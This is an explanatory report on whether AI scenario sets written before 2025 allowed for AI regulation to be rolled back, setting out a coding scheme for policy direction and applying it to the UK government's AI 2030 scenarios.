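# Did AI scenarios written before 2025 allow for regulation to be reversed?

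## AI scenarios and the assumption that rules only tighten

AI scenarios are structured stories about how artificial intelligence might develop and how governments, companies and the public might respond. Government offices, research institutes and individual researchers wrote many of them between about 2018 and 2024. In 2023, while some were being written, governments were moving to regulate AI. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October, and the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025.

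Most AI scenarios written before 2025 probably gave readers little reason to prepare for regulation to be reversed, because their AI rules got stricter or stayed the same and were rarely undone. Reading the scenarios can settle whether this is true, but some don't specify which way the rules moved, and others leave policy out on purpose. A reader who can distinguish these cases can find what any set of scenarios assumes about the direction of policy and judge whether that assumption left a plan untested against the loss of a rule it depended on.

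### Scenario sets and forecasts

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of the term and found a good deal of agreement, although writers on foresight have complained for decades that there is none. In the definition they assembled, a scenario is a plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A scenario set is several contrasting stories of the future, published together so that planners can test a plan against each. A scenario's governance storyline is the part of it about AI laws, oversight bodies and international commitments.

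A forecast gives the outcome its author thinks most likely, or the probabilities of several. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, made the classic case against relying on forecasts. He ran the business environment division of Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, and he thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today, which works until there is a major shift, when a good forecast would have been most useful. Wack gave the example of summer 1981, when the median of five prominent forecasts put US growth for 1982 at 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

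AI has also been hard to forecast. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which the predictions only narrowly beat chance, although a separate analysis of other AI questions found better results. The group still supports forecasting and suggests that researchers use scenarios to choose which questions to forecast. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners need to know how likely those scenarios are relative to each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises government planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to tie changes of plan to observable triggers.

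Scenario authors often decline to give odds. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the latest set from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explicitly treats the likelihood of each story as out of scope. It would be unfair to mark such a story wrong because it did not come true. It is fairer to check whether any story in the set contained the kind of thing that happened. For the revoked US order, that means a story in which a government, in any country and at any time, withdraws an AI rule it already had.

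Scenarios differ in purpose, however. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) uses an older division into predictive scenarios (what will happen?), explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can we reach a given target?). In a normative story, the rules may tighten simply because tighter rules are the target, so readers can't infer whether its author thought they could later be undone. That reason doesn't justify leaving reversal out of a set of explorative scenarios, which is meant to cover what can happen.

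### How authors build a set

Scenario writers usually start from critical uncertainties, which are factors they judge both important and hard to predict. They draw an axis for each factor and describe its two ends. They then combine ends from different axes, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write a narrative for each of the few that remain.

Wack's first attempt at scenarios, at Shell's French company in 1970, combined two uncertainties to give four possible scenarios. The first uncertainty was whether large or small amounts of natural gas would be available. The second was the French oil regime, which favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share, and which France might have to change to fit European Community policy. Wack considered two outcomes for the regime, "no change" and "liberalization", so half of the possible scenarios involved looser regulation.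 He did not include a stricter regime, which shows that a scenario axis can leave out a direction without anyone remarking on it.

Each further axis doubles the number of combinations, so *n* axes with two ends each give 2ⁿ. GO-Science used five axes for the set it wrote in 2023, which made 32 combinations. Its team then checked every pair of ends for those that could not plausibly occur together, a procedure called morphological analysis, which left 13 combinations. Experts voted on those, and five became stories. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 variables, several values for each, and 15,116,544 possible combinations. To narrow these down, Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts on how each variable would turn out, used a computer to look for clusters in the answers, and wrote four scenarios from the results.

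The pruning of scenarios deserves as much suspicion as the choice of axes. If the participating experts think repeal is far-fetched, they may vote out a future that includes it, and the published set will not show that it was considered. Convergence Analysis says the four clusters predict the future only as well as the expert forecasts behind them. According to *Polyscene* (2026), workshops consider a limited number of factors and produce three to five narratives, so some futures never get explored.

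A set of scenarios can also vary widely while sharing the same assumption about a particular question. Wack's next effort, for Shell as a whole, had four scenarios. One was free of surprises, and another had half the economic growth of the first. In a third, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take, and in the last, coal and nuclear energy reduced the demand for oil. All four assumed that the producer governments would raise their take when they renegotiated their agreement with the oil companies in 1975, though by different amounts.

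Having rules tighten in every scenario is not necessarily a fault. Wack separated uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. His example was a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later. A predetermined development should appear in every scenario in a set. Writers who had AI rules tighten in all their scenarios were treating the direction of policy as predetermined, and the dispute is over whether that was justified.

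### End states, dated storylines and policy-off writing

The form of a scenario affects how much a reader can learn about the direction of regulation. End-state scenarios describe a target year, such as 2030, but include little about the path to it. For example, one variable in the study by Kilian and colleagues records which international governance bodies are in place when advanced AI arrives. If those bodies are weak, governments may never have built strong ones, or they may have built them and then dismantled them. The variable would be the same in both cases, although a planner would want to prepare quite differently for the second.

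Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, beginning with a history of 2022, then taking it as given to write 2023, and so on to 2026. He was reacting against stories that start with an ending and arrange events to reach it. By 2026 in the scenario, various countries have introduced rules against AI-powered propaganda where there were none, but the rules are patchy and often poorly enforced. They might apply to Facebook but not to the *New York Times*.

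Dates also let later readers check how far off a story's timing was. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo's piece placed US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. His piece follows a single trajectory, the most realistic he could manage at the time, with no alternative in which events go differently, so it is closer to a forecast than to a set of scenarios.

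Policy-off scenarios describe a future in which the government that commissioned them introduces no new policy, so that officials can test policies against the result. The standard example is GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the set written in 2023. It covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and includes no new action by the UK government. This is a requirement of the method, not a forecast, and GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios can still include action by other governments, so it makes sense to ask whether they show regulation abroad tightening or loosening.

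A set of scenarios can be both policy-off, meaning it leaves out new policy, and end-state, meaning it describes a future without the steps leading to it. Such a set gives the reader less information about whether regulation could be reversed than its length suggests.

### The monotonic assumption

The assumption at issue is that AI governance never becomes weaker than it was. It tightens or it stands still. Mathematicians call a quantity that moves in only one direction monotonic, hence the name. Write G(t) for the strictness of governance at time t. The monotonic assumption is then the condition

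G(t₂) ≥ G(t₁) for every pair of dates with t₂ later than t₁.

The monotonic assumption uses "greater than or equal to", so a scenario in which rules stay the same satisfies it. For example, if a parliament argues about an AI bill for five years and passes nothing, the rules in force never get weaker. A rollback is the repeal, withdrawal or weakening of a rule, institution or commitment already in place, so a failed proposal does not count as one.

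A single rollback anywhere in a story breaks the condition, even if the story ends with stricter rules than it began with. On a rough scale of strictness from 0 to 5, scored each year, a story that runs 1, 2, 2, 3 satisfies the condition, while one that runs 1, 3, 2, 4 breaks it in the third year. The later rise to 4 is a re-tightening, meaning new rules adopted after a rollback. An end-state set does not distinguish the paths 2, 2, 2 and 2, 4, 2 because they finish at the same point, although only the second contains a reversal.

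The scale can be crude, since the condition only requires judging which of two moments had the stricter rules. But in the same year, Brussels may tighten its rules while Washington loosens its own, or a government may drop a reporting duty and add an export control. A single G for the whole world would combine these changes into a number that means very little, so it makes sense to keep a separate G for each government and each kind of rule.

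A story can also fit the assumption that rules only tighten without its author holding it. If rules tighten in one story out of five, that shows only that the author thought this could happen. The inference is much stronger if rules never loosen in any of the five and the format of the set allowed for that. Authors can state the assumption outright, but they can also build it in implicitly by drawing a policy axis that runs from today's rules to stricter ones. No scenario made by combining the ends of that axis with those of other axes will then include a rollback.

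### What authors had seen by 2024

AI scenarios written before 2025 came out while governments were mostly adding rules. In May 2019, the member countries of the OECD, a club of mainly rich economies, and several non-members adopted a set of non-binding AI principles. In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, also non-binding. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with duties that start to apply in stages. The Act is binding law and carries fines, so the rules were becoming stricter as well as more numerous.

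Some scenario work was a response to the EU's draft AI Act. Kieslich and colleagues had 119 people in EU countries write short stories about generative AI and the news five years ahead, then asked them about the transparency duties in Article 52 of the draft. They observed that the draft referred repeatedly to "reasonably foreseeable risks", so regulators and companies would need a way to foresee them. Researchers who turned to scenarios because of the coming law would naturally take its arrival for granted.

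Governments did not always add rules. Some proposals failed, as when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, in September 2024. That veto left existing rules unchanged, but New Orleans rolled one back. Its city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in July 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit. The rollback affected only one technology in one city.

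## How to code a storyline as tightening, standing still or reversing

*Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2016) tracked 47 reforms to 19 families of EU environmental law that politicians had openly wanted to cut. It coded each change as 1 for expansion, 0 for no change, –1 for dismantling, or "n/a" where it was mixed or unclear. Sixteen of the 19 families were cut at least once, although scholars had long assumed that EU policies could expand but would hardly ever shrink, partly because so many governments and institutions must agree before anything changes. Expansion and no change were still both more common than cuts.

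The same codes work for AI scenarios but are harder to apply. Gravey and Jordan could compare two versions of a directive, whereas a reader of scenarios may have only one sentence about 2030 and has to work out whether the author meant that anything had changed.

Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, observed that studies typically count any departure from the status quo as change, whatever its direction. They also objected to measuring policy by its effects, and found no consistent link between clean air rules and pollution in 24 rich democracies from 1976 to 2003. Similarly, AI accidents in a scenario aren't evidence that its rules were loosened, so a coder should go only by what the author wrote about the rules.

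### Choosing the scenario sets

A scenario set qualifies if it was written between 2018 and 2024, is mainly about AI, contains either several contrasting futures or one dated path, and mentions AI laws, oversight bodies or international commitments in at least one story. The date of writing is used rather than the date of publication because the question is what authors allowed for before 2025. GO-Science's 2023 set therefore qualifies, even though it was published in 2025.

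The coder should settle the list of scenario sets before judging the direction of any storyline. Anyone who starts from the thesis that AI scenarios ignored rollback will remember the sets that fit it and may never look for the others. In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) ask researchers who code only part of the available material to explain how they chose it.

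Gravey and Jordan's figures show how much the choice of cases can matter. Across all 47 reforms, about 12 per cent of the changes in the number of policy instruments were cuts. Among the 18 reforms that did not follow an open call for cuts, the figure was 6 per cent. They pointed out that an unrepresentative sample was good enough for their purpose of finding out whether dismantling happened at all. But the charge that rollback was rare in AI scenarios is about frequency, so testing it requires a list of scenarios compiled without regard to whether they include rollback. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review of 59 computer science papers from one decade that used scenario methods, shows one way to do this. A coder who works this way also keeps a list of the scenario sets that failed the test for inclusion, with the reason for each.

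Each story also needs a label for its purpose: predictive, explorative or normative. These categories come from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006), which notes that one study can contain several types, so stories in the same set may need different labels. Explorative stories are the best test of whether scenarios allowed for regulation to be reversed.

### From sentences to a code

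The coder next copies out every sentence about AI rules, regulators or international agreements, and notes beside each one the government or body that acts, the date, and the direction of the change. If one sentence contains two events ("the treaty held, but the agency lost its budget"), the coder splits it. Kieslich and colleagues did something similar with their 119 stories about AI and the news, collecting the quotations behind every code in one document so that the whole team could read them.

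The coder should also note whether each rule is in force. The codebook in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has five options: in force, adopted but not yet in force, in draft or committee, proposed, and expired or withdrawn. Otherwise it is easy to mistake a proposal for a rule, and most AI policy on paper consists of proposals. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) draws on a collection of 1,233 policy instruments, of which 428 were in force, 792 were pending and 13 were dead. A search of six US Congresses for the same work found 558 bills with AI in their titles, of which 14 became law, so a story in which an AI bill dies describes the usual outcome.

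Only then does the coder judge the storyline as a whole, separately for each government in it:

- **Reversing:** there is at least one rollback, whatever the government does afterwards.
- **Tightening:** it adds or strengthens rules at least once and never weakens any.
- **Standing still:** the author describes the rules at more than one date, or says outright that they do not change, and nothing moves.
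- **No direction given:** the author describes the rules at one date only, or leaves them out.

Some reforms tighten some rules and reverse others, for instance by adding duties for large developers while exempting small ones that used to be covered. Gravey and Jordan did not let expansion in one part of a law cancel dismantling in another, and the same rule should apply here. The exemption counts as a reversal even if the reform makes the law stricter overall.

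### Weak rules and weakened rules

It is easy to mistake "weak regulation" for "weakened regulation". Adjectives such as "patchy", "fragmented" and "light-touch" describe how strict regulation is, but not whether it used to be stricter. To code a rollback, the reader needs a verb or time word that shows a change, such as "repealed", "relaxed", "lapsed" or "no longer". The propaganda rules in Kokotajlo's story are patchy, but there were none before, so the direction is tightening.

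A law that stays the same while the technology moves on can also be miscoded as a reversal, because it looks like a loss of control. One participant in the study by Kieslich and colleagues imagined a future with "legislation severely lagging behind". *New policy dynamics in more uncertain times?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2021) describes the same difficulty in two studies of EU air quality policy. Steinebach and Knill found "continuous policy expansion" between 1980 and 2014, while Gravey and Moore found a sharp fall in ambition after 2002. Both were right, because Gravey and Moore had measured EU policy against World Health Organisation guidelines, which had become much stricter. Some scholars call this failure to keep up "dismantling by default".

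By that standard, almost any AI law left unchanged for five years would count as dismantled. The concept is useful for asking whether the rules are good enough, but a planner who fears that a particular reporting duty will disappear needs to know whether anyone repeals it. This report therefore compares a government's rules with its own earlier ones, and codes a law that falls behind the technology as standing still.

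A storyline that never mentions regulation also needs its own code. Someone who writes 2,000 words about jobs without mentioning a regulator may expect the law to stay as it is, or may have left regulation out because it was outside the topic. "Standing still" is for storylines that describe the rules over time and show no change.

### Failed bills, delays and drift

Four kinds of event can all sound like a retreat from AI regulation, and only one of them is a rollback by definition.

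| Event | Invented example | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A new government repeals a duty to report safety tests | Reversing |
| Failed proposal | Parliament votes down a licensing bill | Standing still |
| Delay | Parliament moves the start of an adopted law from 2027 to 2029 | Standing still, logged as a delay |
| Agenda drift | A yearly safety summit turns to trade, and its earlier agreements stand | Standing still, logged as drift |

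Delay is the most debatable of these. Postponing a duty that does not yet apply leaves the rules in force as strict as before, but it hurts companies that had planned for the original start date and people who relied on the law to protect them from then on. The question will come up for any law that starts to apply in stages, as the EU's AI Act does. It is reasonable to code a new fixed date as a delay, and to code an open-ended postponement, or the suspension of a duty that already applies, as a rollback. An open-ended postponement leaves no date to plan for, so the government has in effect withdrawn the commitment.

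Drift can also turn into rollback. If the countries at the summit formally withdraw from an earlier declaration, or close a body the declaration set up, the coder records that event separately.

### How open a set is to rollback

Two sets of scenarios that include no repeals can still differ in how open they are to rollback, so each set also gets a code for one of three degrees of openness.

The way a scenario set is built may rule out rollback. Convergence Analysis mentions the existence of international AI safety standards as one parameter for building scenarios. Its value can be "yes" or "no", so it can't represent standards that were adopted and then abandoned. A study's purpose can also rule out rollback. Hua and Belfield, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, tested how well the EU could enforce its competition law under different kinds of AI development. Their five variables give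 486 combinations, but none of the variables is a change in the law, because they were testing the law itself.

In other sets of scenarios, rollback is possible but never happens. The stories run over several years, and governments pass laws and set up agencies, but nobody undoes any of these changes. These sets are the real evidence for the charge that scenarios neglected reversal. One such story proves little, but the more stories and policy changes a set contains, the less likely it is that repeal is missing by chance.

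Finally, a set counts as depicting rollback if even one of its stories contains a clear case, because a planner who used the whole set would have had to think about that possibility.

Each government is coded separately. Convergence Analysis notes that a parameter that is fixed for one actor might be a lever for another. In a policy-off set, the lever is the commissioning government's policy, so this type of set rules out rollback only by that government.

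*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses narratives of AI's future with a list of questions, including whether the text presents AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for people to shape it. The answer doesn't show whether an author allows for regulation to be reversed, because an author can leave room for people to shape AI through regulation and never imagine them repealing any.

### A scale of strictness

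Direction codes show which way a government moved but not how far. For that, a rough scale from 0 to 4 is enough:

- **0:** nothing specific to AI
- **1:** voluntary principles or company pledges
- **2:** an official body that tests models if developers agree
- **3:** binding duties to report to the government
- **4:** binding approval before a model's release

This report uses its own scale to compare stories with events, and no published codebook contains it. A government's score is the highest step at which it has a measure in force. The scores only show order, so a fall from 3 to 1 is larger than a fall from 3 to 2 but can't be read as twice as large.

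*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which builds on a project that classified more than 1,000 AI governance documents, uses a different rubric. It grades how fully a document covers a topic. "Good" coverage typically takes a paragraph or several dedicated sentences, so a long voluntary framework could score higher than a one-line ban.

The 0 to 4 scale can miss important changes because it records only the strictest kind of rule a government has. It doesn't measure how many companies a rule covers, so a government stays at 3 even if it raises the threshold for reporting duties so that they apply to two companies instead of twenty. It also doesn't count the number of rules. When the EU rewrote its bathing water law in 2006, it removed 26 instruments, such as limits on particular pollutants, and added 10. The scale could miss a change of that size.

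The scale also leaves out enforcement, so a regulator's score stays the same even if it loses half its inspectors. Gravey and Jordan left enforcement out of their coding because changes in it are hard to interpret without detailed knowledge of how each country applies its laws. The codebook for the twenty jurisdictions has a separate field for whether a body has formal enforcement powers, regardless of whether it uses them on AI. Scenarios seldom include enough detail to fill in even this field.

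Finally, each score applies to only one government at one level. According to a panel proposal from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), the EU may dismantle a policy while its member states expand theirs, or the reverse. The same can happen between the US federal government and the states.

The direction code takes priority over the scale. Gravey and Jordan's 2021 chapter contrasts absolute measures, which grade each policy on a fixed scale, with relative ones, which compare a policy with its predecessor. Absolute grades are easy to compare, but a gain in one respect can cancel a loss in another. A storyline that narrows a reporting duty therefore counts as reversing, even if the score is 3 before and after.

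### Two invented passages

The first passage is easy to code. Norland is an imaginary country.

> (1) In 2025 Norland has only a voluntary code for AI companies. (2) In 2027 parliament makes developers report their safety tests to the government. (3) A new government repeals the law in 2029, and companies go back to the voluntary code. (4) In 2031, after an AI system empties thousands of bank accounts, parliament bans the release of any large model without official approval.

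| Sentence | Direction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | Gives the starting level |
| 2 | Tightening | 1 to 3 | A binding duty replaces reliance on a voluntary code |
| 3 | Rollback | 3 to 1 | The repealed law was in force |
| 4 | Re-tightening | 1 to 4 | New rules follow the rollback |

The storyline is reversing, although Norland ends up far stricter than it began.

The next passage sounds gloomier about regulation and is much harder to code.

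> (1) By 2030 Norland's AI regulation is weak. (2) A licensing bill never got through parliament. (3) Parliament has delayed the start of the 2026 reporting law until 2031. (4) The AI safety institute is still open, but its staff now mostly help companies win export orders. (5) At the yearly AI summit, nobody talks about safety any more.

Sentence 1 gives a level of regulation but no direction. Sentence 2 describes a failed proposal. Sentence 3 describes a delay, because the law has a new date. Its score can't be 3 yet because the reporting duty does not yet apply. Sentence 5 describes agenda drift, since no country has withdrawn from anything.

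Coders may disagree about the remaining element, the institute. One may say that the storyline is standing still because the institute still exists and no one has changed its legal powers. Another may take the word "now" to mean that the staff used to do something else, presumably testing models. On that reading, the government has let an existing institution weaken, which is a rollback, and the score would fall from 2 to 1 or even 0. The second reading is closer to the definition of rollback, but it depends on earlier work that the author never described.

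The coder should mark a storyline like this as disputed and count the results twice, once treating disputed cases as rollbacks and once not. Treating them as rollbacks is the harder test of the thesis that rollbacks were rare. If rollbacks are still rare on that count, the result does not depend on how someone read the word "now".

### Checking that coders agree

At least two people should code the stories independently. In the study by Kieslich and colleagues, two authors each coded the same 30 stories, compared their categories and merged them. One of them then coded the rest, and the whole team settled the final scheme over three long meetings. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, warns that when coders discuss their disagreements, one may give way to a senior colleague or the two may trade concessions. He recommends that someone who did not do the coding resolve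 disagreements and keep a dated record of every change to the codebook.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of stories that both coders put in the same category. Two coders who guess will sometimes match, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ – pₑ) / (1 – pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of storylines on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people code the same 20 storylines and each finds two rollbacks, but only one storyline is on both lists. They agree on 18 of the 20, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance they would both say "rollback" 1 per cent of the time and both say "no rollback" 81 per cent of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44, which looks low given that they disagreed on only two storylines.

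This is a problem here because kappa will tend to be low if rollbacks really were rare. Conry-Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they changed the split between two categories from 50–50 to 90–10, agreement stayed at around 82 per cent while kappa fell from 0.67 to 0.42. They suggest reporting percentage agreement as well as kappa in such cases.

Silent storylines raise the figure instead. Coders can easily agree that a storyline never mentions regulation, and those matches can make them look better than they are at the difficult judgements. In another of the simulations, two good coders had a kappa of 0.76, which rose to 0.83 when a quarter of the matches came from missing data. Coders should therefore set silent storylines aside before they calculate agreement on direction.

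The 0 to 4 scale needs a different statistic, because ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 0 and 4. Krippendorff's alpha can take the order of the steps into account, and *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a methods guide, notes that it also handles several coders and missing values.

None of these statistics can show that the coders were right. Everyone who codes these stories now knows that a US president revoked an AI order in 2025, so two coders may both read a vague line about fading oversight as a prediction of it. Halpin thinks that agreement statistics suit codebooks that outsiders are meant to apply, and that using them only to show consistency within a team risks an "illusion of rigor". With only a few dozen storylines, publishing the sentence behind each code is more useful, because a sceptical reader can then recode it.

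## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios, read for policy direction

The British government's AI 2030 scenarios are a good first set to code because GO-Science published its method, its scores and the stories in full. It also rewrote the set in 2026, after US policy had changed direction, so a reader can check whether the new stories reflect that change. Both versions are explorative, so they could include a government reversing its own rules.

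### Five uncertainties, none of them regulation

Work on the scenarios began in April 2023, and the team had to hurry so that the results could feed into the Bletchley summit that November. The five scenarios first appeared in October in *Future risks of frontier AI*, which drew on more than 50 experts. By January 2024, the date on the full report, the team had consulted over 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments. GO-Science published the full report in April 2025, three months after President Trump revoked Biden's order, but kept the January 2024 date without adding any mention of the revocation.

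The team began with a list of 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Treating each as an axis with two ends gave 32 possible combinations. Of these, 13 passed the plausibility check, and experts picked the five they found most diverse and interesting. GO-Science acknowledged that the axes were "unrealistically binary" and restored detail when it wrote the narratives.

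The five uncertainties do not include how strict AI law will be. Regulation does appear on the geopolitical axis, where countries "align regulations" at one end and "take regulations in different directions" at the other. But this axis measures only whether countries agree. Governments would count as aligned if they all repealed their AI laws together, and one that broke away would reduce alignment whether it loosened its rules or tightened them.

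GO-Science commissioned workshops on the scenarios with 32 members of the public in three places, and wanted them to be able to discuss laws. The original five uncertainties would not have allowed that, so the organisers rewrote one of them, "constraints", to include stricter regulation and stronger laws. The experts had already chosen the scenarios by then.

The omission is a little surprising because *Future risks of frontier AI* lists legislation and regulation among the things a numerical forecast may fail to reflect, and scenarios were supposed to help with this kind of problem.

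The five stories that came out of the process are these:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** open source developers release very capable but unsafe systems in the late 2020s, and criminals and hostile states use them too.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** big technology firms sell reliable, specialised systems that put many people out of work.
- **AI "Wild West":** many developers, some of them in authoritarian states, sell moderately capable systems, and fraud spreads.
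- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge:** a large company launches what seems to be artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as people at most mental tasks, and nobody can test it fully.
- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slow, the systems keep making mistakes, and investors leave.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the scenarios score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for global cooperation, in the same order. GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future to give officials something difficult to plan for, so the low scores are not a prediction that countries would fall out. A score of 1 is consistent with a country abandoning its AI rules, but also with a trade war in which every rule survives.

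### Fifteen turning points and no change of policy

Each narrative describes 2030 and lists "key turning points in 2025" to explain how the world got there. The scenarios therefore mostly describe an end state, and 2025 is the only date they give along the way. By coincidence, Trump revoked the US order that year.

| Scenario | Turning points in 2025 | Changes of government policy |
|---|---|---|
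| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips; open source researchers turn to systems that need less computing power; hostile actors follow their work closely | 0 of 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data centres run short and prices jump; AI vendors earn more from specialised products; inflation persists, and firms replace expensive workers with AI | 0 of 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Tools for phishing and identity theft appear on the dark web; new online platforms launch and are slow to work out how to moderate content; AI products from authoritarian states go on sale worldwide | 0 of 3 |
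| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new model design removes doubts about further progress; companies that use AI to help workers do better than those that cut jobs; competition speeds up development; AI drives a major medical breakthrough | 0 of 4 |
| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" sets off a brief financial crisis; the media mock AI companies for promising too much | 0 of 2 |

None of the 15 is a change of government policy. Companies, investors, criminals and journalists change the course of events in 2025, but no parliament or regulator does. The two closest to a policy change are the conflict that interrupts the chip supply, which presumably involves governments but is not an AI rule, and the slow start on content moderation, which is up to the platforms.

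GO-Science did consider other kinds of sudden reversal. In AI Disappoints, investors abandon AI and researchers despair at the "rapid U-turn". In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, GO-Science asks whether fears about safety will cause a U-turn in how much people use AI, but it does not ask whether there will be a U-turn in regulation.

The turning points include no new law, regulator or treaty, so the count doesn't show regulation increasing either. On this evidence, the team left policy out rather than assuming that it only gets stricter.

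### What happens to rules in the narratives

The narratives contain more about governance than the turning points do, but still not much. Regulation tightens most clearly in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. Governments and leading companies declare during the 2020s that they will collaborate on safe AI, and they make some progress, mainly on safety measures. By 2030 the new system has passed "the agreed checks and guardrails". GO-Science doesn't specify whether an official body does the checking, so this is a 1 or a 2 on the 0 to 4 scale. Countries then fail to agree on what to do about the newest systems, but they keep the existing measures.

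AI Disappoints has the highest score for cooperation. Governments become more willing to work together towards the end of the decade, partly because climate change is getting worse, and the public wants better regulation, but nobody adopts any. The code is therefore "no direction given", although a generous reader could say that things are heading towards tightening. In its policy advice, rather than in the scenario itself, GO-Science warns that slower progress could lead policymakers to treat AI as less of a priority, which would be drift.

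In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the big companies follow emerging standards of good practice, and conflict between blocs then makes a joint response to the open source systems difficult. In AI "Wild West", the authorities can't keep up with the volume of misuse, and democracies and authoritarian states want different things from any global agreement. Both narratives describe governance that is too weak, but neither shows a direction of policy change, because neither indicates that governance used to be stronger.

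AI Disrupts the Workforce has the only sentence in the five narratives that might describe a rollback. In this scenario, heavily regulated sectors such as construction have been slower to automate, but "as regulations change in other countries", they call for the UK to do the same. The natural reading is that foreign governments have relaxed their rules so that firms can automate more, and British firms press Britain to follow because they don't want to be left behind.

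However, the word "change" is weak evidence of a rollback. No country is named, and the regulations could be building rules that have little to do with AI. The calls could also come from construction workers who have seen other countries protect jobs. This storyline should therefore be marked as disputed. If disputed cases count as rollbacks, one in five stories in the 2023 set includes a rollback. Otherwise, none do.

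The report also has ten "wildcards", two for each critical uncertainty, which GO-Science considered possible but too unlikely by 2030 to include in the main scenarios. In one of them, "Global dissonance", countries compete fiercely, introduce export controls and try to build their own chips. Safety is "disregarded" as they concentrate on making AI more capable. The export controls tighten regulation, while the disregard for safety is only a hint of loosening. It could mean that governments repealed safety rules, stopped enforcing them or never had any, or that companies cut corners.

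The most explicit discussion of relaxing AI rules came from the public workshops. Some participants thought that if AI proved as weak as in the AI Disappoints scenario, constraints and safety could be eased somewhat to help it along, as long as this did not compromise safety. They were describing what they wanted to happen, so their comments don't affect the scenario's code. Still, after one workshop, people with no special knowledge of AI could see an economic reason to loosen the rules.

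### The Paris precedent

The evidence chapter includes a real reversal, in a passage on whether cooperation over climate change might spread to AI. GO-Science notes that the United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. In the terms used here, President Trump's withdrawal was a rollback, and President Biden's return a few months later, after an election, was a re-tightening.

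The team treated this as evidence about the conditions for cooperation in general. It observed that the Paris Agreement depends on countries such as the US and China staying committed, and asked whether world leaders would follow through on their climate plans and what this might mean for AI. It did not ask whether the US could leave an AI commitment in the same way. The team could have asked this without predicting the result of the 2024 election, since new presidents had already twice reversed their predecessors' decisions on the agreement.

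By contrast, the chapter's overview of AI governance has a table of five initiatives, all of them additions or proposed additions: the UNESCO recommendation, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that then had 29 members), the G7's Hiroshima process, the EU's AI Act and the White House's "AI Bill of Rights". The table omits Biden's executive order of October 2023, though it came out three months before the date on the report. From this overview, GO-Science asked whether global governance would be coordinated or fragmented by 2030, but it did not raise the question of whether the initiatives would still exist.

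### Whether the policy-off rule is an excuse

GO-Science described its rule for excluding policy from the scenarios in two ways. This weakens the defence that it is unfair to criticise the scenarios for lacking a policy reversal if they were designed to leave policy out. In its advice on how to use the scenarios, GO-Science said it had left out "any potential policies from the UK government". In the background section, it said it had avoided "any such government interventions", without specifying a country. The list of principles combines the two versions, stating that the team designed the scenarios without UK government intervention and avoided imagining "any new regulations".

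The narrow version applies only to Britain, so it can't explain why the scenarios include no American repeal. Foreign governments do act in them. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, Western countries bring some chip production home.

The broad version might cover the revocation of an American order, since revoking an order is something a government does. But the phrase was "such" interventions, which refers to new policy ideas that officials want to test. A British official doesn't need to test the American revocation as a policy idea, because it is part of the conditions under which the official's own idea has to work. "New regulations" is an even weaker excuse, because a repeal doesn't add any.

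The team also did not follow the broad version, which would have ruled out all government action. Their narratives include governments collaborating on safety and foreign regulations changing. The rule could therefore excuse the missing US reversal only if it excluded repeals but allowed several other kinds of action by foreign governments, and nothing in the report suggests this.

The defence is still partly convincing. Writers told to avoid new policy will probably avoid politics in general, and the instruction was worded loosely enough to encourage that. This may be why the narratives have so few policy changes of any kind. With so few, the absence of a clear repeal is weak evidence about what the authors believed.

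The set therefore gets two codes for openness, one for the UK and one for all other governments. The way the scenarios were built rules out a rollback by the UK. It allows one by any other government, but none clearly happens.

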